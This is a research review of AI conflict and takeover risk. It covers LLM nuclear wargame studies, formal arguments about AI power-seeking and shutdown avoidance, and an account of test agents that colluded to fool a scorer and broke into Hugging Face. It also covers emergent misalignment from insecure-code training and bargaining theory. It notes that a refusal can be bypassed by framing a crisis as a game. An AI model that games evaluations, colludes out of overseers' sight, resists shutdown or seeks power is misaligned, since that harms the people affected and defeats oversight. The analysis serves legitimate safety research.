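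The models in the benchmark were also unpredictable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A rival that studied such a model's record could easily misjudge what it would do next. But running a prompt several times could also be a safeguard. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts with mixed results, so requiring all five runs to agree before the system recommends a nuclear option would have blocked most of them. This rule wouldn't help with consistent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

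Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell whether the models are more aggressive than experts would be. The fixed options also leave out much of diplomacy. When the researchers allowed "None of the above" as an answer to a sample of prompts, the models used it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

### What the simulations measure

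The models could have escalated because it was the best way to play, because they had learned to escalate from human writing, or because the set-up pushed them to. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found some support for the last explanation. It describes a wargame between two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves, and they avoided war even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

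League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the assigned goal or the free choice of moves explains the contrast with Payne's results. Even if the goal fully explains the contrast, their finding would not be very reassuring, because people who deploy AI agents usually give them goals, and someone who uses an AI in a border dispute will probably want to win it.

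Other changes to a scenario's wording also affect how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models in a game about sovereignty over Greenland escalated more when the scenario emphasized coercion, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least aggressive of them. In the benchmark, the added sentences raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not raise it significantly for the other five models.

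Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

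Some results do look like recitation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game. In the benchmark, the rate of nuclear options averaged 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. But a model that changes its advice to fit the country is partly predicting what people expect of that country, so its advice is weaker evidence of what it would do on its own behalf.

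The leaders in Payne's games also had personalities. One was a young, Harvard-educated president who worried about looking weak, and the other was an unpredictable premier of humble origins. Gemini's remark that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool" partly reflects the second description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is good reason to think the models' dispositions mattered, although there were too few games to measure how much.

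The rules rewarded escalation, so skilled play probably explains some of it, but not all. Under the same rules, GPT-5.2 kept to a losing strategy in game after game. A model's style also doesn't carry over reliably from one game to another. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude played aggressively and won, while GPT-5.2 played passively and lost. In Chupilkin's games, Claude Sonnet was the most peaceful model and GPT-5 the most warlike, with 96% of its games ending in war. The model versions differ, so this is only weak evidence that the games caused the reversal.

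A model may also behave differently when a decision isn't presented as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An AI might therefore refuse in a real crisis where the same model escalated in a simulation. But a user could get past the refusal by describing a real crisis as a game.

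Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use wargames with language models to guide policy without an auditable case that this is safe, and that for now they should be used as stress tests. It seems reasonable to read the results above as stress tests too. Payne's games show that a restrained model can become aggressive when the situation changes, which is useful to know even if nobody can say how often it would happen in practice.

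League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether players choose from a menu and whether the game assigns them a goal. To be relevant to the arguments about bargaining, the experiment would also need to offer the players a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and record how often they fail to reach it.

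## Whether takeover arguments require a coherent long-horizon optimizer

A takeover can happen even if only one side wants a fight. If an AI could seize control from people and prefers the result to any deal they might offer, its attack isn't a conflict in Clifton's sense, because the AI wouldn't regret attacking. In that case, bad guesses and broken promises matter less than the AI's goals and how far ahead it plans.

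### The classic argument

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He also argued that almost any such goal would give the AI reason to stay in operation, keep its goal, become smarter, improve its technology and gain resources, because these would help it achieve the goal.

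Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* extends the argument by claiming that the first superintelligent AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by being first. The AI would also have a reason to use that advantage, since people are made of useful atoms and depend on resources that it could use for other things. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructs the argument, the first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and the reason to cause human extinction.

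Bostrom argued that developers might not catch such an AI in testing, because an AI with a dangerous goal would behave well until it was too strong for human opposition to matter. He called this the treacherous turn. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that if he is right, no amount of good behavior could rule out that an AI is dangerous.

Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to preserve itself relies on a long horizon, because it assumes that the AI has a goal that extends some way into the future. An AI that cares only about its answer to the current question would not have this reason to stay in operation. The argument depends little on perfect consistency, and Bostrom, like Grace and Bales, doubts that an agent has a strong reason to remove every inconsistency.

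Takeover arguments also require the AI's goal to last. Bostrom, like Omohundro, expects most AIs to protect their goals from change, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI could let its developers replace its goal without being instrumentally irrational, although it might still resist.

The assumption that an AI maximizes expected utility matters most to takeover arguments when the AI's goal is modest. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, but thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it miscounted. If each check halves this doubt, it falls to about one in a million after ten checks, and an eleventh would still help slightly. Bostrom points out that a maximizer would keep checking, and keep gathering resources for more checks, as long as it had nothing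 better to do and lost nothing it cared about. An AI that stopped once it was sure enough would have no use for the extra resources.

A takeover by many copies of an AI requires some unity among them. Copies can work together if they all want paperclips to exist, but they are rivals if each wants to be the one making them. Even copies with the same goal must all wait for the right moment. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Models whose errors vary from one attempt to the next, like those in *The Hot Mess of AI*, would be bad at waiting, though people would still have to notice the premature action and understand it.

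### Takeover or a deal

Suppose an AI could attempt a takeover with a 90% chance of gaining 100 units of resources and a 10% chance of gaining nothing. People offer it 10 units for certain if it stays peaceful. An AI that values every unit equally expects 90 units from the takeover, so it attempts it. An AI that has no use for more than 10 units values the takeover at only 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it accepts the deal. Both AIs maximize expected utility and satisfy all four axioms, so we can't infer from an AI's coherence alone whether it would attempt a takeover.

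Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to make the AI prefer the deal. If the AI's utility is the square root of its resources, the takeover has an expected utility of 0.9 × √100 = 9, while the deal has a utility of √10, or about 3.2. People would have to offer 81 units to match the takeover. The AI that accepts 10 units does so because it wants little, not just because it dislikes gambling.

Even an AI that wants little will accept the offer only if it trusts people to honor it. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that people will take the 10 units back, the deal is worth 8 units to it and it prefers the takeover. Such an AI stays peaceful only if it thinks the deal is more likely to hold than the takeover is to succeed.

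An incoherent AI can also choose to attack. Suppose it prefers a takeover to a deal with people, the deal to its present job, and its present job to a takeover. No utility function fits these preferences, but if its only options are the deal and a takeover, it attacks. If it later made its preferences consistent, it could become more or less dangerous, depending on which preference it reversed.

### How far ahead the AI looks

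Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that people might switch off. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it operates, and people switch it off with probability p in each period. Alternatively, it can confront them. This takes one period, has a one-off cost C, always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown for good. The AI multiplies the value of a future reward by a discount factor γ for each period it has to wait, so an AI with γ close to 1 is patient. The two options are worth

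cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore confronts unless C, its loss from conflict, exceeds about 49 periods of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it confronts only if C is below about 3.7. With γ = 0.5, it never confronts, even if the risk is 50% per period and C is zero, because it would give up a reward now for later ones it hardly values.

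Whether a discount factor counts as patient depends on the length of a period. If a period is a day, an AI with γ = 0.99 values a reward a year away at about 2.5% of the same reward today. Few people would call that a long horizon, yet this AI would confront, because a takeover in the model takes only one day. If it took 69 days, during which the AI earned nothing, the AI would do better to cooperate. So the AI's horizon has to be long compared with the time a takeover needs, and that time would probably shrink as AIs became more capable.

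The model also favors confrontation by assuming that a takeover cannot fail and that the AI has no objection to harming people. If a takeover could fail and failure meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI would need about a 51% chance of success to prefer confrontation, even if C were zero. Saklakov represents an AI with good values by making C so large that the AI never prefers confrontation.

In a second part of the model, people can respond by trusting the AI or by shutting it down first. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by confronting them, because people who expect an attack do better to strike first, as a declining state does in a preventive war. The people in the model have nothing to offer the AI, though. If they could credibly promise to cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, cooperating would be worth 91 to the patient AI, and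 the largest loss it would accept to confront them would fall from 49 to 8. But they would lose much of their ability to correct the AI, which they might need if its goals were bad.

### Whether most goals favor seizing power

Saklakov draws on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that ideal rationality makes an AI seek power in general. He imagines Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices Sia would be more likely than chance to make.

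He finds only three biases. The first is toward keeping options open. If Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one, it lets the first go 90% of the time, because that prize is its favorite only 10% of the time. The second is toward keeping its present desires, since new ones might lead it to choose things it doesn't now want. The third is a slight bias toward acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to a hundred different outcomes is usually about average overall, so it is rarely the best option.

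These biases don't amount to a drive for survival or resources. Suppose Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A bias toward having more choices later makes Sia more likely to play. The biases could also be very small. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that the claim that most goals lead to the same intermediate aims is "mostly false."

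Gallow's result is a strong objection to deriving a takeover from rationality alone, and it holds even if future AIs are perfectly rational. But random desires are a strange model of an AI. Sia's desires attach to whole histories of the world, so knowing that it wants a disease cured on a large budget tells us nothing about whether it wants the same disease cured on a small one. Money and computing power are useful because they help with many ordinary projects, and drawing desires at random removes that connection. Developers, by contrast, train AIs to finish projects. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Gallow's result doesn't apply to shutdown, because stopping an AI early sets back any goal that requires it to keep running.

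Gallow doesn't deny that resources would help Sia, but he denies that it would therefore pursue them, just as he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire although the money would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that pursuing some power doesn't imply pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Proponents of the takeover argument have to show that AIs would have no such scruples.

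Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One agent was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. He doubts that such errors will make AIs indifferent to human disempowerment, because language models understand a great deal about morality. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also argue that AIs may want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power and still care a little about people in other states.

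An AI's chance of success matters as well as the strength of its desire. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In the takeover example, an AI that values every unit equally would accept the deal if its chance of taking over were 5% instead of 90%.

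### Arguments that ask for less

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tries to argue for takeover risk without assuming that AIs maximize utility. The AIs he worries about outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. An AI with inconsistent preferences could meet all these conditions.

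Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build such AIs, and that it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. Some AIs would then seek power on a large scale, and together they could permanently disempower almost everyone. In 2021 he estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised the estimate to above 10%.

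Carlsmith adds up the power that all power-seeking AIs take, so his argument doesn't require one AI with a decisive strategic advantage, or copies that share a goal. It still requires AIs whose objectives give them a reason to seek power despite the effects on people, so Thorstad's objection applies to it too.

Arguments based on comparisons with other species seem to require even less coherence and long-term planning. People have inconsistent preferences and rarely plan more than a few decades ahead, yet the survival of chimpanzees now depends on what people do. Most farmers who cleared forests for crops were not hostile to chimpanzees. AIs with inconsistent goals could perhaps similarly displace people as a side effect of many ordinary projects.

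Carlsmith calls the comparison "far from airtight." Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AIs.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that individual intelligence explains human dominance. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean, because modern people inherit what millions of others learned. A single AI that is somewhat smarter than a person therefore shouldn't be able to do what a whole society can. But Grace also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating, so people may not be much safer even if this argument is right.

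Grace's other objections concern goals. She calls a system a "pseudo-agent" if it tends to bring something about without seizing every opportunity to do so. A household robot built from a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, might keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do it. Customers might prefer such AIs, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace accepts that real agents fall along a spectrum, and she finds even humans alarming, though they may not be very far toward the maximizing end.

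Many goals are also too short-term or too easy to satisfy to justify a takeover. Grace gives the example of wanting romance. Controlling the universe might help her find a partner, but trying to take it over would be an unreasonable way to do so. She grants that a takeover would be easier for an AI, but says nobody has shown it would be easy enough to be worthwhile for most goals.

Grace also thinks the argument proves too much. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual and seek power, yet most people don't expect them to end the world. Grace anticipated the reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part, and answered that the argument about AI should then state which differences matter. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers her objections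 or that the objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument.

In one of her scenarios, most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output, and few AIs act on their own. That scenario is now outdated, because companies train agents to work for hours on a task. The objection about short-term goals has held up better, because a customer's task ends when the customer has what they want. But a short-term goal may limit the damage less than one would hope.

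### The Hugging Face break-in

The best public evidence on this point is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

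The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible but still wanted a passing score. They believed the automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to fool it, and that search led to the break-in at another company. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

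This seems to be a case of large-scale harm without a long-range goal. The agents wanted a score on a test that lasted a few days, and their activity wound down after many of their runs ended. They still sought information and access as means to that score, much as Bostrom's argument predicts for agents with more ambitious aims. The case also makes Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o look less reassuring. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, so a model that gives the right answer about a hypothetical case may not act on it when it has a task to finish.

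The agents don't closely resemble ideal maximizers of their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. They may have expected others to return the favor, or they may have cared about the group's success. Agents with many different tasks were able to cooperate without a shared plan for the future because one way of fooling the scorer would have helped them all.

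A break-in is much less than a takeover, though, and an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no obvious reason to hold on to power afterward. The evidence is also incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. They didn't investigate a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

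The more worrying finding for the takeover argument may be that the project could continue after any one agent stopped working on it. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, another agent with the same task arrived, received the first one's notes, and went on to coordinate hundreds of others. More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches. A group like this could pursue an aim for a long time even if each member planned only a few days ahead, provided that newcomers adopted the aim. Developers could stop this by cutting off the agents' means of communication, which is probably easier than changing what the agents want, but they would have to discover the communication in time. In July, the attack began after the agents had been using their message board for more than two days.

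## Whether conflict research should study idealized agents or present systems

Researchers who want to prevent conflict between AIs can prove theorems about idealized agents or run experiments on current language models. The idealized agents may never be built, and the current models may be obsolete long before an AI could start a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk does both kinds of work.

### Safe Pareto improvements

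The center's theoretical work is about safe Pareto improvements, changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor AI. A will demand a 50% share no matter what. B will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses, so B will set off the device unless something changes.

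Suppose each AI adds a clause to its strategy that applies only against rivals that also have one. Each AI still makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, it proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because both make this proposal, they fight a less destructive war. In a more ambitious version, they agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

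Neither AI has lowered its demand, and they didn't have to agree on a fair split. Kokotajlo's two AGIs, which went to war over rival definitions of bullying, could have adopted a clause like this without settling their argument.

But would each AI want the clause? DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study expected-utility maximizers that bargain through programs able to read each other's code. They prove that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player always prefers a program that can renegotiate. Under similar conditions, each player also prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least up to a certain minimum, which is the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.)

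In the commitment race over 100 units, the efficient outcomes were 50–50, 60–40 and 40–60, so each agent's lowest efficient payoff is 40. If both lock in a demand for 60, under the theorem, each gets at least 40, compared with 10 from a fight. They could do this by taking 40 each and leaving 20 units unused. The paper also proves that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum.

The guarantee can still backfire if it changes what the agents demand. Let p again be the chance that the rival locks in. With the fallback, locking in is worth 60(1 − p) + 40p and waiting is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p, so locking in is better unless the rival is certain to do the same. The fallback makes a clash much less harmful, which removes the main reason to avoid one. Both agents lock in and get 40 each, compared with the 47.5 each expected in the original race's mixed equilibrium.

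DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Agents may refuse to take part unless they know that doing so won't lead their rivals to demand more, and theorists haven't settled how to state this condition. One version requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if its rival had not taken part. Another requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part. Suppose an AI locks in a demand of 60 against everyone because it expects most rivals to have the clause. It passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known that this rival lacked the clause. The race example suggests that the second test matters, since two agents that pass only the first can still end up with 40 each.

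### What the theorem asks of learned agents

The theorem assumes that the agents choose their commitments independently. Real AIs may not, because companies release them at different times and one AI might broadcast its commitment to influence another's. Independence is probably the least worrying assumption, since DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the core argument didn't seem to need it.

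The theorem's assumptions about beliefs are harder to defend. Suppose A offers the fallback only to rivals that bargain no harder against agents with the clause than against agents without it. A then has no reason to expect B to bargain harder, since B would lose the fallback by doing so. But B might react to something cruder, such as whether A uses a clause, perhaps because B fears that A would exploit any response to the details. Learned agents seem especially likely to do this. A language model trained on thousands of stories about negotiation might treat any offer to limit the damage as a sign of weakness and raise its demand without working out what it could lose.

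Learned agents most clearly violate the assumption that agents can verify each other's counterfactual behavior. Agent A has to know what agent B would have demanded if A had committed to something else. A can read the code if B bargains through a short program. But if B is a neural network, the best A can do may be to run a copy of it many times, and the copy might behave differently if it detects a test. Present models don't even behave consistently, since their advice in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark often changed when researchers repeated a prompt.

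Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to take certain actions. These suit learned agents better, because checking them doesn't require reading a network's weights. However, others can detect a broken promise only after the fact, which is little help if an agent promised not to use a doomsday device.

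Surrogate goals might also avoid the problem, because a rival would only need to verify that the AI's goals had changed. In the earlier extortion example, T demands 30 from V and threatens to spend 5 doing 50 in damage. Suppose V builds a successor that minds T painting a certain wall blue as much as it minds the real damage, and painting the wall would cost T 4. The successor gives in to either threat 80% of the time. Threatening real damage is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23 to T, and threatening to paint the wall is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 4 = 23.2, so T chooses the second threat. V's average loss, measured by its original goals, falls from 34 to 24, because a painted wall does V no harm.

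This requires great precision from a learned agent. If the successor gave in to the wall threat only 79% of the time, that threat would be worth 22.86 and T would go back to threatening real damage. DiGiovanni suggests reducing the threatener's loss from carrying out the surrogate threat, to compensate for the risk that the target won't take it seriously. But in this example, even if the threatener lost nothing by carrying it out, the surrogate threat would work only if the successor gave in to it at least 77% of the time.

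### Measuring traits in present models

Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can be given a surrogate goal. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes a project to try several methods of doing this and check how each affects the model's abilities and its response to other threats. Most of the agenda concerns traits that could make an AI start or escalate a conflict, such as spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk, and a tendency to punish wrongdoers too harshly. It also covers abilities an AI may lack, such as finding a deal that benefits both sides.

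Taylor says that a system prefers a result only if, in a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions it believes will bring that result about. A model that acts spitefully in one game doesn't meet this standard. The agenda doesn't assume that powerful AIs will be best described as pursuing goals, and it suggests asking which traits would be dangerous if they aren't.

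Nobody can stage a real standoff between powerful AIs to check a test's predictions. Taylor's substitute is to check how well each test predicts behavior in settings that researchers can stage. Researchers can also compare different tests of the same trait, change the wording slightly, and repeat the work on models of different sizes. Maxime Riché, a researcher at the center, set out to train models to be spiteful in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and then look for spite in other settings.

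The Center on Long-Term Risk now lists this agenda as superseded. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* shifts the emphasis from measuring harmful traits to understanding and steering how they emerge, and also covers motives for causing suffering outside conflict. The center explains that it has no access to the future systems it worries about and that no single path to catastrophe stands out, so it wants findings that would be useful in many scenarios.

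A persona, in this work, is a set of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learned from. Training a model to show one of the traits can bring out the others. The clearest evidence comes from work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to half the time, claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the models seem to have learned something about the kind of character who secretly writes bad code.

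The training data needn't contain anything harmful. In another study, GPT-4.1 learned to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture, and then gave misaligned answers to the original experiments' questions 15.9% of the time. If personas work this way, a company might accidentally make a negotiating AI spiteful while training it for something else.

Researchers at the center and elsewhere have also found a partial remedy, called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it afterward. In a toy example, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction told the model that it always speaks Spanish. Once the instruction was removed, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. Prompts that resemble the instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, though a later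 version of the method reduced this by training on some safe examples under varied prompts.

These experiments are about code, tastes and languages, so they are relevant to bargaining only by analogy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announces that the work on personas will narrow to malevolent ones, which should bring it closer to the traits that matter in conflict.

### Testing for hasty commitments

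The center's tests of whether models endorse hasty commitments draw on both kinds of research. Some tests give a model a high-stakes decision, along with the time and tools to look into alternatives, and check whether it commits without doing so. Others check whether a model can recognize a safe Pareto improvement when given the definition, and whether it treats disputed questions in the theory as settled. DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents.

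The tests focus on clear mistakes, which seems wise because theorists disagree about much of the rest. The center posted a brief report on its first tests in the first half of 2026. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, a guide, discusses what should count as a clear failure. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that clear failures will turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

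The Center on Long-Term Risk has recently put most of its effort into personas. For 2026, it planned to hire one to three researchers for that work and one conceptual researcher (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). Six of its eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements. The center describes its progress on the theory as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity," and in August 2026 it scheduled a four-week online course to find more people.

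DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, expects that transformative AIs will most likely be better placed than humans to implement safe Pareto improvements, because they will be better at making commitments. On this view, people's job is to keep the option open, since early decision-makers might rule it out by accident, AI companies might ignore it, and AIs might reason about it poorly. CLR is still asking experts for feedback on these plans and wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

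### Early mistakes

DiGiovanni agrees that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help. The case for working on the theory now is therefore that the stakes are too high to accept the remaining chance that they won't, and that people could unknowingly make AIs less likely to use them.

Suppose a company forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to check in with humans, and expects it to add very little risk of misalignment. I am less sure that the exception is safe, because it would give an AI that wanted to change its values a reason to put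 itself out of human reach.

A theorem about idealized agents can reveal a mistake of this kind before any AI can make it, and the theorem doesn't depend on how engineers build the AI. Experiments can't do that, but they can find a fault in a model that a company is about to release, and the company can then fix it and rerun the test.

The main weakness of experiments is that the results may not transfer. Taylor is "fairly uncertain" that research on contemporary models will produce methods or insights that apply to much more advanced ones, and expects more of the benefit to come from what researchers learn by doing it. The crisis simulations support this caution, because if a model's behavior doesn't carry over reliably from one game to another, it's hard to be confident that a successor several generations later will behave the same way.

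### Whether ideal models are still needed

Assuming perfectly rational agents made more sense when nobody knew how advanced AI would work. It narrowed the possibilities enough for researchers to reason about worst cases. Some people now argue that the assumption is no longer useful, because the most powerful AIs will probably be successors of today's language models. Researchers can study how training teaches such systems to bargain, and which splits they would propose out of habit. On this view, future AIs will be about as flawed as large government agencies, though in different ways. If we can't trust them to work out good bargaining rules, we could train enough of them to favor a particular rule, which later AIs would then adopt as the obvious choice. We would have to do this before the leading companies settled on their training data.

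The reply is that greater capability doesn't correct every flaw. Suppose an AI plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the AI reasons that its copy will make the same choice, it cooperates and gets 3. If it reasons instead that its choice can't cause the copy to do anything, it betrays and gets 1. It won't see this low score as evidence of a mistake, because given that the copy betrayed, cooperating would have earned it 0. A more capable version might make the same argument more clearly and still betray.

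DiGiovanni, citing Cooper and colleagues, writes that such attitudes "aren't self-correcting," and asks how far the attitudes of early AIs and humans could shape later AIs' incentives to use safe Pareto improvements. Clifton and DiGiovanni argued earlier, in *Winning isn't enough* (2024), that picking the decision theory that "wins" offers very little guidance. However "winning" is defined, they argue, we end up either calling a very wide range of decisions rational or adopting an objective unrelated to our ultimate goals.

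This is a good answer to anyone who expects capable AIs to sort out bargaining by themselves, but a weaker defense of studying idealized agents. If a developer scored AIs on their earnings against copies of themselves, the AIs would probably learn to cooperate, whatever they might have concluded by argument. An AI's attitude to decision theory may therefore depend largely on its training. Experiments can show which attitudes different kinds of training produce, though few people would think to test for them without the theory.

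### What should move the effort

DiGiovanni has said that if testing current models turns out to be less informative than hoped, the center would put more effort into conceptual research and into preparing AIs to help with it. But uninformative results could also come from a badly designed test.

To test transfer more directly, researchers could rank twenty models by how spiteful they are in short games, then check whether the ranking predicts which of them reject a mutually beneficial settlement in a long negotiation. They could repeat the test when the same companies release their next models. If a training method that reduced spite in one generation also reduced it in the next two, that would be a strong reason to fund more experiments. If the rankings in successive generations were unrelated, we would learn little about future models by measuring traits in present ones, and theory would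 be the better investment.

The work on personas relies on an assumption that may not always hold, and researchers could test it. The center's agenda treats the assistant produced by later training as roughly a recombination of characters from the original training text. It acknowledges that this is more likely to be true of training to follow instructions than of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If heavy reinforcement learning of this kind produced agents whose traits no longer came in humanlike combinations, results about personas would be much less relevant to them.

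Theory about idealized agents would lose much of its practical value if engineers found no way for a learned agent to prove what it would have demanded in other circumstances, and surrogate goals also proved too imprecise to attract threats. It would become much more useful if companies began to delegate negotiations to short programs that both sides can read. The verification that the theorem requires would then be realistic even if the model that wrote the program was far from rational, although the model would still have to choose a sensible program.

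Cheap AI labor might also change how much time people should spend on theory. The center is developing a benchmark to find out which parts of the theoretical work AIs can do. If AIs could do most of it reliably, people should probably spend more of their time on experiments and on persuading companies to act. But DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at this kind of reasoning, and checking a conceptual argument is often slow.

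It is an open theoretical question whether surrogate goals work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. An AI that sets its demands first does so when it has nothing to lose from surrogate threats, so it may set them too high. Answering this question should take priority over most experiments, because if the order matters, developers would need to act before their AIs begin to negotiate over anything important.
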